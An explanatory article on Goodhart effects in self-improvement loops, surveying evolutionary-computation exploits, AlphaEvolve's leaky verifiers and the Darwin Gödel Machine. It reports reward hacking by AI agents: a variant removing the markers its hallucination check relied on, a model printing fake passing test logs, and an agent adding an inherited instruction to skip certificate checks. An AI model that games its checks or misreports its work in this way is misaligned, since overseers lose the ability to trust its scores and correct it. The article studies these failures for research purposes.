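# Goodhart effects in self-improvement loops: when a system optimises its own fitness proxy

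## What does a self-improvement loop measure, and how can the measure mislead it?

A self-improvement loop proposes changes to a system, scores each changed version, keeps the one that scores best, and repeats the process from there. The system can be a program, a language model's written instructions, the model's weights, or its harness, which is the code around the model that controls its tools, memory and search. Programmers have used this method for decades under the name artificial evolution. In newer loops a language model writes the changes, and in some of them it changes its own code.

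A self-improvement loop selects on a fitness proxy, a number that people can compute, such as the share of benchmark tasks the system solves. The proxy stands in for something they cannot compute, such as how well the system will do the work they want from it. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. The law also applies to schools and sales teams, but a self-improvement loop is unusually exposed to it because the loop applies the same measure repeatedly and often has no other information about whether the system is improving.

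### One round of the loop

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes the step that these systems share. The loop holds one current version, the incumbent, and a proposer, usually a language model, drafts several rewrites of it. In the paper's experiments, the model reads the current instruction and four failed tasks, then writes four alternatives. The loop counts how many more tasks each rewrite solves than the incumbent does on the same set. If the best rewrite is ahead by any margin, it replaces the incumbent. The next round starts from the new version, and most systems reuse the same tasks.

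*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts the loop with diagnosis. In one example, a coding agent keeps submitting untested patches. The loop finds the pattern in its records, proposes a line for the prompt that requires a test run before each submission, tries the new prompt on separate coding tasks, and keeps it. This is not yet recursive, because the procedure for improving the agent has not changed. A recursive loop also revises the improver, the part of the system that proposes and makes changes. In the recursive version of the example, the agent replaces its old procedure for adjusting its own training, a single fix based on failure counts, with a search over several candidate fixes, and later rounds use the new procedure.

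*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with this design. The model that proposes edits, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, can edit its own prompt and procedure. To be accepted, an edit must not lower the score by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, and it must not cost more than 1.5 times as much as the incumbent. If an edit raises the score by more than 0.3, the loop holds it for a person to review, presumably because a jump that large is more often a measurement error than a real improvement.

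### Why these systems test their changes and do not prove them

An older design would use proofs instead of a benchmark. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only once it has proved that the rewrite brings more utility than carrying on unchanged. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program itself, the environment and the utility function. Carrying on unchanged includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available given those axioms, not just a local improvement.

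The drawback, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gate that demands proofs misses infinitely many true improvements when performance means whether a program halts and gives the right answer. A computer can in principle list everything a fixed proof checker would accept, but no computer could list all the true improvements. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would let a machine prove that a reworded prompt makes a language model better at fixing bugs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which presents a coding agent that edits itself, therefore requires experimental evidence of improvement instead of proof.

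Testing restores a limited guarantee. Moser and colleagues prove that, with a time limit on every test and a finite list of candidates, a simple exhaustive check finds an improvement whenever the list contains one and never accepts a false one. But "improvement" in that theorem means a higher score under the time limit, so whether an accepted change serves the goal depends on how well the score represents that goal.

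### Selection score, audit score and true performance

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, write the selection score that drives the loop as r = u + e, where u is true performance, the average result over all the cases the claim is about, and e is the error the scoring adds. An audit is a second estimate of u, with its own error, whose tasks and grader had no part in the loop's choices.

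The second condition is easy to fail. *Infinity Machine* calls one of its two task sets "held-out", but those tasks help to decide which edits survive, so here they count as part of the selection score. Tasks the loop never touched can also make the result look better than it is, if the language model that grades them also grades the selection tasks and favours long, plausible answers in both.

In an invented example, designers want a coding agent to repair whatever bugs customers send in. They cannot measure that, so they collect 100 old bugs and count how many of the agent's repairs pass the tests. At the start 60 pass, and we assume the agent would also fix 60% of customers' bugs. After twenty rounds of self-improvement, 78 pass.

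Suppose 6 of those 18 points are a real improvement, because the agent now reproduces a bug before changing the code. Another 5 are luck, because the agent behaves differently from run to run and the loop kept versions that happened to run well. The remaining 7 come from a long list of hints, added to the prompt, about the particular software libraries in those 100 bugs. An auditor gives the old and new agents several hundred fresh bugs, with tests that other people wrote, and they score 60% and 66%. The new agent's true performance, which nobody observes, may be different again. It might be 64%, because customers describe their bugs more vaguely than either collection does and the hints make the agent a little worse at handling vague descriptions.

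The gap between selection score and true performance has grown from 0 to 14 points over the rounds. This growth is proxy drift, and the audit would estimate it at 12 points. The transfer ratio summarises how much of the improvement is real by dividing the audited gain by the gain in selection score over the same rounds. Here it is 6 divided by 18, or one third. A ratio of 1 would mean that the whole gain carried over.

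The ratio makes sense only if the two scores share a scale, a condition that Chen and colleagues attach to any comparison of development gains with audited ones. It is also noisy. Hu and Tang found that scoring a loop's first and last versions on 64 untouched tasks removes the average bias from its reported gain but leaves any single estimate off by about 6 points. With an error of that size in the invented audit, the ratio could be anywhere between zero and two thirds.

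### Stalls and falls

When the selection score rises, the loop has stalled if true performance stays flat and has produced a fall if true performance drops. With the same 18-point rise on the benchmark, the transfer ratio would be zero if the audit score stayed at 60% and negative if it dropped to 55%. A stall wastes the computing budget, whereas after a fall the designers would have done better to keep the version they began with. They cannot distinguish a stall, a fall and real progress using the selection score alone, because its curve can look the same in all three cases.

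Chen and colleagues show that random scoring errors alone can make a stalled loop appear to improve. Suppose the loop tries 99 proposals, all exactly as good as the original, and each score carries an independent random error. The loop will still accept about four proposals on average, because each sets a new record score, but the expected audited gain is zero. Errors in real loops are correlated because the candidates face the same tasks, so this calculation is a reference point rather than a forecast. Something similar happened in a robotics study they cite, where the loop's changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

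Moser and colleagues construct a noise-free case in which an agent's benchmark score rises while its ability falls. With 100 tasks, the first agent can solve every one but is too slow to finish any within the benchmark's time limit, so it scores zero. Each round makes it fast on one more task and makes it fail outright on another. After 50 rounds, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 50, and the number of tasks the agent can solve given enough time has dropped from 100 to 50. The gate measured the timed score correctly at every step. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have exposed the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend such tests.

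This proves that performance can fall, but it does not establish how often that happens. Hu and Tang derive a second way it can happen. If most proposals are slightly harmful and the scoring is too coarse to detect the harm, performance drifts downwards even though every accepted change is scored as a gain. They saw this decline in their exploratory runs, but it did not replicate in their preregistered runs.

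### Goodhart's law and its four types

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) repeats, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem earlier and independently.

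Neither man said much about the mechanisms involved. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. The examples in the table are invented and use the coding agent from above.

| Type | How the link between score and goal breaks | In the coding-agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is the goal plus some error, so picking the top score also picks a favourable error | The best of 20 new prompts passes 66 tasks, partly through lucky runs, and does worse on a second try |
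| Extremal | Selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds | Under a time limit faster agents are usually better, until the fastest ones are those that abandon hard bugs |
| Causal | The loop acts on something that goes along with the goal but does not produce it | Good repairs tend to come with long explanations, so the loop asks for longer explanations; the grader's marks go up and the repairs stay the same |
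| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal manipulates the score | The agent pursues a pass and not a working repair, and rewrites the tests so that anything passes |

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional type as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Shrinking high scores towards the average partly corrects for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that this removes the predictable disappointment but does not necessarily lead to a better choice, because it adds no information to the measure. The extremal type is a problem because it can occur without warning. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate, so that a relationship between readings and damage learned in ordinary weather fails in a storm.

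The causal example follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when training optimises too hard against a model that scores answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the scoring model may learn to reward length itself, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper predicts that causal and regressional effects will look alike in its experiments, which is a good reason not to treat the types as a diagnostic test. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that the types often occur together.

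The line between causal and adversarial Goodhart effects is even blurrier in a self-improvement loop. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which is causal if the teacher is the person relying on the scores and adversarial if the teacher is someone else with other aims. A coding agent that rewrites its own tests could be either, depending on whether the improver counts as the designers' tool or as a party with its own goal. Raising the measured score this way without serving the intended goal is usually called reward hacking, and it doesn't require malice. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any search through a large enough space of programs will include some that behave adversarially, even if nobody put them there.

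They also suggest that the effects appear in a rough order as optimisation power increases, with regressional effects first, followed by causal, extremal and finally adversarial ones. This is a rule of thumb, not an experimental result. If it holds, ten healthy-looking rounds of a loop are little evidence that the fiftieth will be healthy, because every round adds more optimisation.

### What repetition adds

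A single choice between candidates can go wrong in all these ways, and in a loop each choice also becomes the starting point for the next. The invented agent's list of hints stays in the prompt, and later proposals build on it. The proposer may also learn about the benchmark as it goes. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, it read failures from the same tasks later used to score its rewrites. When that happens, new proposals can aim more and more narrowly at the tasks still unsolved.

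An incumbent that won partly by chance has an inflated score, and when tasks are reused, every later candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It may protect the loop from bad changes, but it may equally block good ones. Their measurements are consistent with lock-in but do not isolate its effect. So repetition does not simply multiply the error of a single round, and we cannot tell from the mechanisms alone whether proxy drift limits how far self-improvement can go or only slows it.

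The problem gets harder when the agent being improved also writes the next improvement. The hope behind recursive designs is that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at editing its own code, but a bad change can damage the part of the system that would have to correct it. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a task-solving agent and its own editing procedure. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks outside the benchmark, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

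## How did programs bred by artificial evolution exploit their fitness tests?

Roesner and Kohno planted the flaw that their agent passed on to its later versions, but in older experiments flaws appeared without being planted. Since around 1980, researchers who breed programs automatically have found winners that passed the fitness test in ways nobody had imagined. Some recorded what they measured, what evolved and how they fixed the problem.

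### Eurisko and the heuristic that claimed credit

Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* explains that some of AM's heuristics proposed ideas and others rated them for utility and "interestingness". AM eventually stopped making new discoveries, apparently because it could not invent heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat therefore designed Eurisko to experiment on heuristics as well.

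*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that kept a record with named slots for each of its concepts, such as a mathematical operation, a weapon in a game or a heuristic. Eurisko's fitness proxy was the Worth slot, which held a number from 0 to 1000 that rose and fell with how useful the concept had been. Another slot named the concept's creator. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, all the creator slots contained "Lenat" at the start, and more and more of them named a heuristic as the program ran.

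The loop sometimes worked as Lenat had hoped. Eurisko took a successful heuristic, H12, and tried to generalise it by changing an "and" to an "or" in its test for relevance. The new version passed the test much more often but was not actually relevant any more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, such as never making that substitution in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each rule only some of the time, recorded the results, and kept the rules that worked.

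H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited but could not see what it was doing so well, so they monitored it. They found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The repair was awkward because Eurisko's heuristics could change all of its code, including any safeguard the group added. The group eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This meant giving up part of Lenat's original aim, which was for Eurisko to rewrite its own control code, but he reports that its attempts to do so had always caused bugs.

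H59 fits causal Goodhart best. A good heuristic tends to appear on the list of discoverers because it helped, but adding its name to the list does not make it more helpful. Calling H59 adversarial would mean treating a short rule as a party with its own goal, although it affected the scores as a forger would have.

Whether Eurisko's most famous success counts as an exploit depends on the goal. Lenat entered it in the national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between designs, wrote rules about why the winner had won, and used them to design the next fleet. It began with about twenty large ships, close to the design the game's creators had calculated to be optimal. After many rounds, the fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily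 armoured, with many small weapons. It won the 1981 tournament, although nobody on the project had played the game before.

Part of the strength of Eurisko's fleet came from quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, and the first hit made no difference. One tiny ship was almost impossible to hit and could hold off an enemy while the rest of the fleet made repairs. The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of the designs illegal or useless. Most of Eurisko's general heuristics still applied, and a very different fleet won in 1982.

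Lenat concedes that these were loopholes from which little could be learned about real navies. If the goal was to build good warships, this is extremal Goodhart, and little of the gain transferred. But he wanted to win the tournament, and victories over human opponents are a fair test of that. They don't show how well the program would have done alone, because Lenat went through its output after every twelve hours or so of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit.

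Eurisko also produced a useful circuit element that computed two logical functions at once, for use in three-dimensional chips. It found no powerful new heuristics in set theory or number theory.

### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

The best-known exploits come from simulated creatures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who copy programs with random changes and breed from the fittest. One of them, Karl Sims, bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in 1994 and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, converting their height into speed. Some somersaulted to travel further.

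Sims let each creature settle before scoring began, so that an unstable starting pose earned nothing. In his swimming experiments, some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulated physics pushed them along. In his jumping experiments, some launched themselves by knocking two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code. After he fixed these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

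Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures by scoring them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced small jumpers but occasionally a tall tower that never moved. His first fix, scoring the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, made the problem worse. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but when he watched these creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

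All this looks like extremal Goodhart, because speed is a reasonable sign of walking ability among creatures of ordinary build, and selection moved the population towards builds for which it is not. But a population of random block creatures contains few walkers, so speed may never have tracked walking ability. In that case the measure was wrong from the start, and the failure does not clearly fit any of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. Lehman and colleagues call such cases misspecified fitness functions.

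In other cases that they collected, the fault lay in a simulator or a formula:

| What the researchers scored | What evolved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Low mechanical stress when a cable stops a landing aircraft (Feldt, 1997) | Forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero | Near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious; the episode contributed to later work on finding software faults by evolution |
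| Movement of soft robots (Cheney and colleagues) | Bodies of only a few cells, for which the simulator used coarse time steps; the robots sank into the ground and the correcting force pushed them along | The researchers increased damping, raised the minimum body size and changed the time-step rule |
| Low energy in an arrangement of carbon atoms (Punch and physicists) | All the atoms at a single point | The physicists patched their model, the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration |
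| Agreement between a model of underground rock and echoes from explosions (Schoenauer) | Chaotic piles of polyhedral rock with very high scores | A geology expert rejected them on sight |

### Programs that behaved differently under test

GenProg repairs faulty software by breeding variants of it and scoring each variant's fitness by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list. This passed the tests, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. It is a fairly clean case of extremal Goodhart, because the tests had been adequate for human programmers, who may make sorting mistakes but do not usually discard the list.

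In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations many perfect scores appeared at once, but the researchers inspected the programs and found they were still broken. One variant had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. The deletion is hard to see as a program pursuing its own interest, because competing programs received perfect scores too. In a third project, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases a better fitness function, or a ban on the offending behaviour, eventually led to properly repaired programs.

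The strongest candidate for adversarial Goodhart is Charles Ofria's experiment with Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves and compete. He wanted to study how these digital organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from getting faster at copying. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb.

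Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped copying when they received those inputs, so the test did not measure their true speed. He changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and would still sometimes copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestor.

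In most of the other experiments, only the score drove selection. Here the organisms were already under selection to copy quickly, and Ofria had added a filter that worked against it. These opposed pressures match the structure of adversarial Goodhart, even though no organism intended anything.

Other cases are hard to classify. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune bred small neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. The best networks ignored nearly all their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could choose correctly by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. Randomising the order fixed the problem. We could call this a causal Goodhart effect, because selection produced correct choices without the learning that usually leads to them, or an extremal one, because the shortcut worked only in an unusual environment.

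### AlphaEvolve and its leaky verifiers

In the breeding experiments above, the changes to programs were mostly random. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also keeps a population of programs and selects among them, but it uses a language model to write the changes. The user usually supplies the verifier, a fixed piece of code that runs each program and returns a score.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, most of which they could turn into a search for an object that maximises or minimises some quantity. Each evolved program is usually a search procedure that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The program's score is that of the object it produces. The search procedures change from round to round, but the language model that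 writes them stays the same.

The paper describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes instead of real solutions. A typical cause was that the verifier checked only a finite set of points for a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive.

The worst example was the first problem the team tried. It asks for a function that does well on a quantity defined by an integral, which the verifier estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it "always eventually" produced a highly irregular one for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. The team did not rerun the problem. They say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, because that restriction worked on closely related problems in the same group. In one of these, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound on a constant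 from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The mathematician Damek Davis could not improve on this in a thorough follow-up using other optimisation methods.

In a second case, AlphaEvolve exploited the way its verifier measured area. The problem was to find how few triangles a network can contain for a given density of connections, and mathematicians already know the exact curve. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph. The verifier joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. The true curve bulges upwards in places, and AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the straight lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The resulting area was smaller than the one under the proven optimal curve.

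To fix this, the team used the known facts that the curve never falls and its slope never exceeds 3. Each point therefore sets a ceiling on the curve to its left and right. The new score was the area under these ceilings, which can never be smaller than the true area, so a gap between points could only make the score worse. The search then converged to the correct curve.

In a third problem, whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another, the team anticipated an exploit. The score measured how far each pair was from touching, and AlphaEvolve might have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the verifier required all contacts to fall inside a fixed cube. In two hours AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with an error of around 10⁻²³, small enough for known techniques to turn it into a proof. Earlier researchers had already proved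 that such arrangements exist, using about four months of computing time for one and a month for another. With eight cylinders the error never fell below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the limit.

Some verifiers involved a trade-off between speed and reliability. For a problem about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined, the team explored a fast verifier that used rounded arithmetic and a slower one that used exact fractions. The resulting bounds were competitive with earlier published ones but did not beat the best result announced by other mathematicians.

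All three exploits, including the anticipated one, fit the extremal type. Numerical integration is accurate for well-behaved functions, and straight lines are a fair approximation unless the points are chosen to make them fail. An adversarial reading is less far-fetched for a language model, which writes code with some apparent purpose, than for random mutation, but selection on the score alone could produce the same objects.

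Across the whole set, AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases, improved on them in several and fell short in others. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), by a different group, summarises the results similarly but does not recheck them. The improvements are credible mainly because mathematical results can be checked unusually strictly. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593, and a mathematical argument turned its approximate arrangement into an exact one. For one problem about sets containing a line in every direction, a second AI system proved that a construction worked, and a third put the proof into a form a computer could check.

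A surprising score can also mean that the researchers' expectations were wrong. On a question about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of what the team believed was achievable. When the team examined its best polynomials, they found that their analysis had overlooked a constraint. This led them to propose two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

### How common are such exploits?

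These cases can't show that any search will exploit its fitness test if it runs for long enough. Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 and picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. People whose experiments went as planned had no reason to write in. The paper says that a mismatch between the intended and the actual target is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but that describes only the share of surprises, and nobody counted the experiments without one.

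Published papers, by contrast, probably understate the problem, because researchers tend to treat an exploit as a bug, fix it and publish the corrected experiment. Neither source includes the exploits that nobody noticed. Researchers caught most of the known ones because of a conspicuous result, such as a score better than a proven optimum, a sudden run of perfect marks or a creature that was visibly falling over. A program that passed its tests 5% more often through a less conspicuous shortcut might well have been reported as a success.

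Georgiev and colleagues come closer to providing the total needed to calculate how often exploits occur, because they set out to report every problem they tried, including the failures. But they do not count how many runs produced exploits, and they had tightened some verifiers in advance. On the integral problem, the system got round the verifier every time they let it propose arbitrary functions, but this result covers only one verifier and one unrestricted search space.

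The evidence on repair has the same bias, but it does show that a search can still succeed after an exploit. The searches behind Sims's creatures, GenProg's programs and the triangle problem all reached good results after somebody changed the test. In the cases that took more than one attempt, the first repair usually blocked one trick without closing the gap that allowed it, as with Krcah's jumpers and Ofria's new inputs. The repairs that lasted tended to remove the reward for a whole class of tricks, as the ceilings did in the triangle problem. In every case a person had to notice or foresee the exploit and then change the score from outside the loop.

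Regressional Goodhart is almost absent from these stories. One reason is that many of the scores had little or no random noise, so luck had less effect on which programs were selected. The other is probably that people are less likely to report a score that was only a few points too high.

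## What have self-modifying agents done to their own metrics?

After one of Eurisko's heuristics began assigning itself credit for discoveries, Lenat's group moved some code out of the program's reach. Anyone who builds a self-modifying agent must also decide what it may edit. In the main experiment on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known recent example, the agents could not edit the scoring code. In a side experiment, they could edit part of the measurement code, and one agent disabled that part.

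### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with one coding agent and let it produce modified copies of itself. The language model inside the agent stays frozen, so only the harness changes. The first agent has only two tools, one that runs terminal commands and one that views a file or overwrites it completely.

Each run produces one new agent in each of 80 iterations. The program first picks a parent from an archive of agents that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where a is the share of benchmark tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks starts out about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%. Once it has nine working children and the weaker agent still has none, their chances are about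 equal.

A second model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and suggests one general improvement, written as a software feature request. The parent implements the request in its own code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, about half of the new agents joined the archive.

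To save money, the researchers score agents in stages. A new agent tries 10 SWE-bench tasks, and if it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. It tries a further 140 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the archive's top two. The first 60 tasks all come from two projects, Django and Sphinx. The agents cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

Keeping weaker agents helped the system improve. The best agent in the SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A version of the system that kept only its latest agent reached 23.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system.

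### What the gains consist of

The Darwin-Gödel Machine's first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and its best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* reports that the best open-source agent of the time scored 51% on SWE-bench, and that one run of the Darwin-Gödel Machine took two weeks and cost around $22,000.

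The changes behind these scores look like ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

The obvious way to cheat was through o1, which was given SWE-bench's hidden tests to diagnose failures and could have passed hints about them to the next agent. It was prompted to suggest improvements that were not specific to any one task, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorised tests when they read the logs and code changes. This is evidence against crude cheating, but a manual reading could easily miss a change that just happened to suit Django.

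On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, the best agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Its gain on the full benchmark was about 0.7 times as large, which slightly overstates how well the improvement generalised because the full benchmark includes those 50 tasks. Evolved agents also beat the starting agent on a benchmark that had played no part in their evolution. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, and the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0%.

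Replacing the language model gave equally uneven results. On SWE-bench, the evolved harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, the harness evolved on that benchmark raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains are too small to be strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues also assume that getting better at these benchmarks makes an agent better at improving itself, which is a separate question.

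### The variant that disabled its own check

The side experiment began with a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling any tool. In one example it printed a full log of six passing tests that had never run. Sakana AI built the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, and its web page, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, lists these fake logs among the cases in which the system "hacked its reward function". That label seems wrong, because SWE-bench grades an agent by running real tests on its code, so a made-up log doesn't raise its score. The log can also hurt the agent's work, because it stays in the context and the model goes on to treat its code as tested.

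Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the loop could fix the fault. The harness wrote special markers into its record whenever the agent actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own plain text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, the agent could earn up to 1 point for a record with no imitations. If the record was clean, it could earn up to 1 more point for using tools in every call to the model. The researchers averaged the scores over three SWE-bench tasks and ran the loop for 150 iterations. They told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

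Variant 96 scored 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's output. The researchers judged that these changes partly solved the problem, without any hacking.

Variant 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In the second, the agent replaced the lines that wrote the markers with a differently structured record, so the check had no markers to find. The researchers discovered this by looking at the code change, which the archive had saved with all the others. They report that the variant still invented tool calls, but they give no separate count. Sakana AI says that agents removed the markers in "some cases", while the paper describes one.

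The consequences of such a change depend on whether later agents inherit it, as with the skipped certificate check in Roesner and Kohno's experiment. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats inheritance as the main difference between self-improving agents and agents that cheat on a single task. The Darwin Gödel Machine may have avoided passing the change on partly by luck. Its selection rule excludes agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, so variant 114 had no descendants if the rule applied in this run. An agent that disabled the check on only two of the three tasks would still have been eligible to become a parent.

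### Side experiments and headline results

The marker episode does not affect the 50.0% result on SWE-bench, because it came from a different run scored on a different metric. It shows what this kind of agent can do when it has access to the check, which it did not have in the main experiment.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an older example, also found during development. Zelikman and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then applied it to itself. For one task, finding a hidden rule in noisy data, they measured accuracy by counting the predictions that matched the answers and dividing by the number of test cases. They had not considered that a rewritten program might return its predictions in an array of a different shape. If the predictions arrive as a column and the answers as a row, the numerical library compares every prediction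 with every answer. With 100 yes-or-no cases, random guessing would then produce around 5,000 matches, an obviously impossible accuracy of 5,000%. The paper reports the problem as a warning to define scores carefully.

An exploit did inflate the headline result of the AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier Sakana AI system. It rewrote machine learning code into programs for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and the company advertised speed-ups of ten to a hundred times. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, a news report that its publisher later updated, carries the company's correction. Sakana AI admitted that the system could find exploits in the benchmark's tasks, tightened its evaluation code, apologised to readers and promised a revised paper. The system optimised other programs rather than itself, but it used the same kind of loop.

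### Measuring the gap between visible and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used 30 programming tasks to try to measure how often loops exploit their scores, which individual cases cannot show. The tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents revise the program they are writing but not their own code, so the experiment concerns the product of a loop and not the improver.

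Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests while it works, and each of these checks one feature. The agent never sees the held-out tests, which check combinations of the same features. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping rows, while a held-out test would require both in a single query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

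Several coding agents ran under three kinds of outer loop. One searches a tree of programs and expands the best so far, another repeatedly revises a single program, and the third does the same but keeps whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. In most combinations of agent and loop, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out scores under all three loops. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 in the abstract), although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

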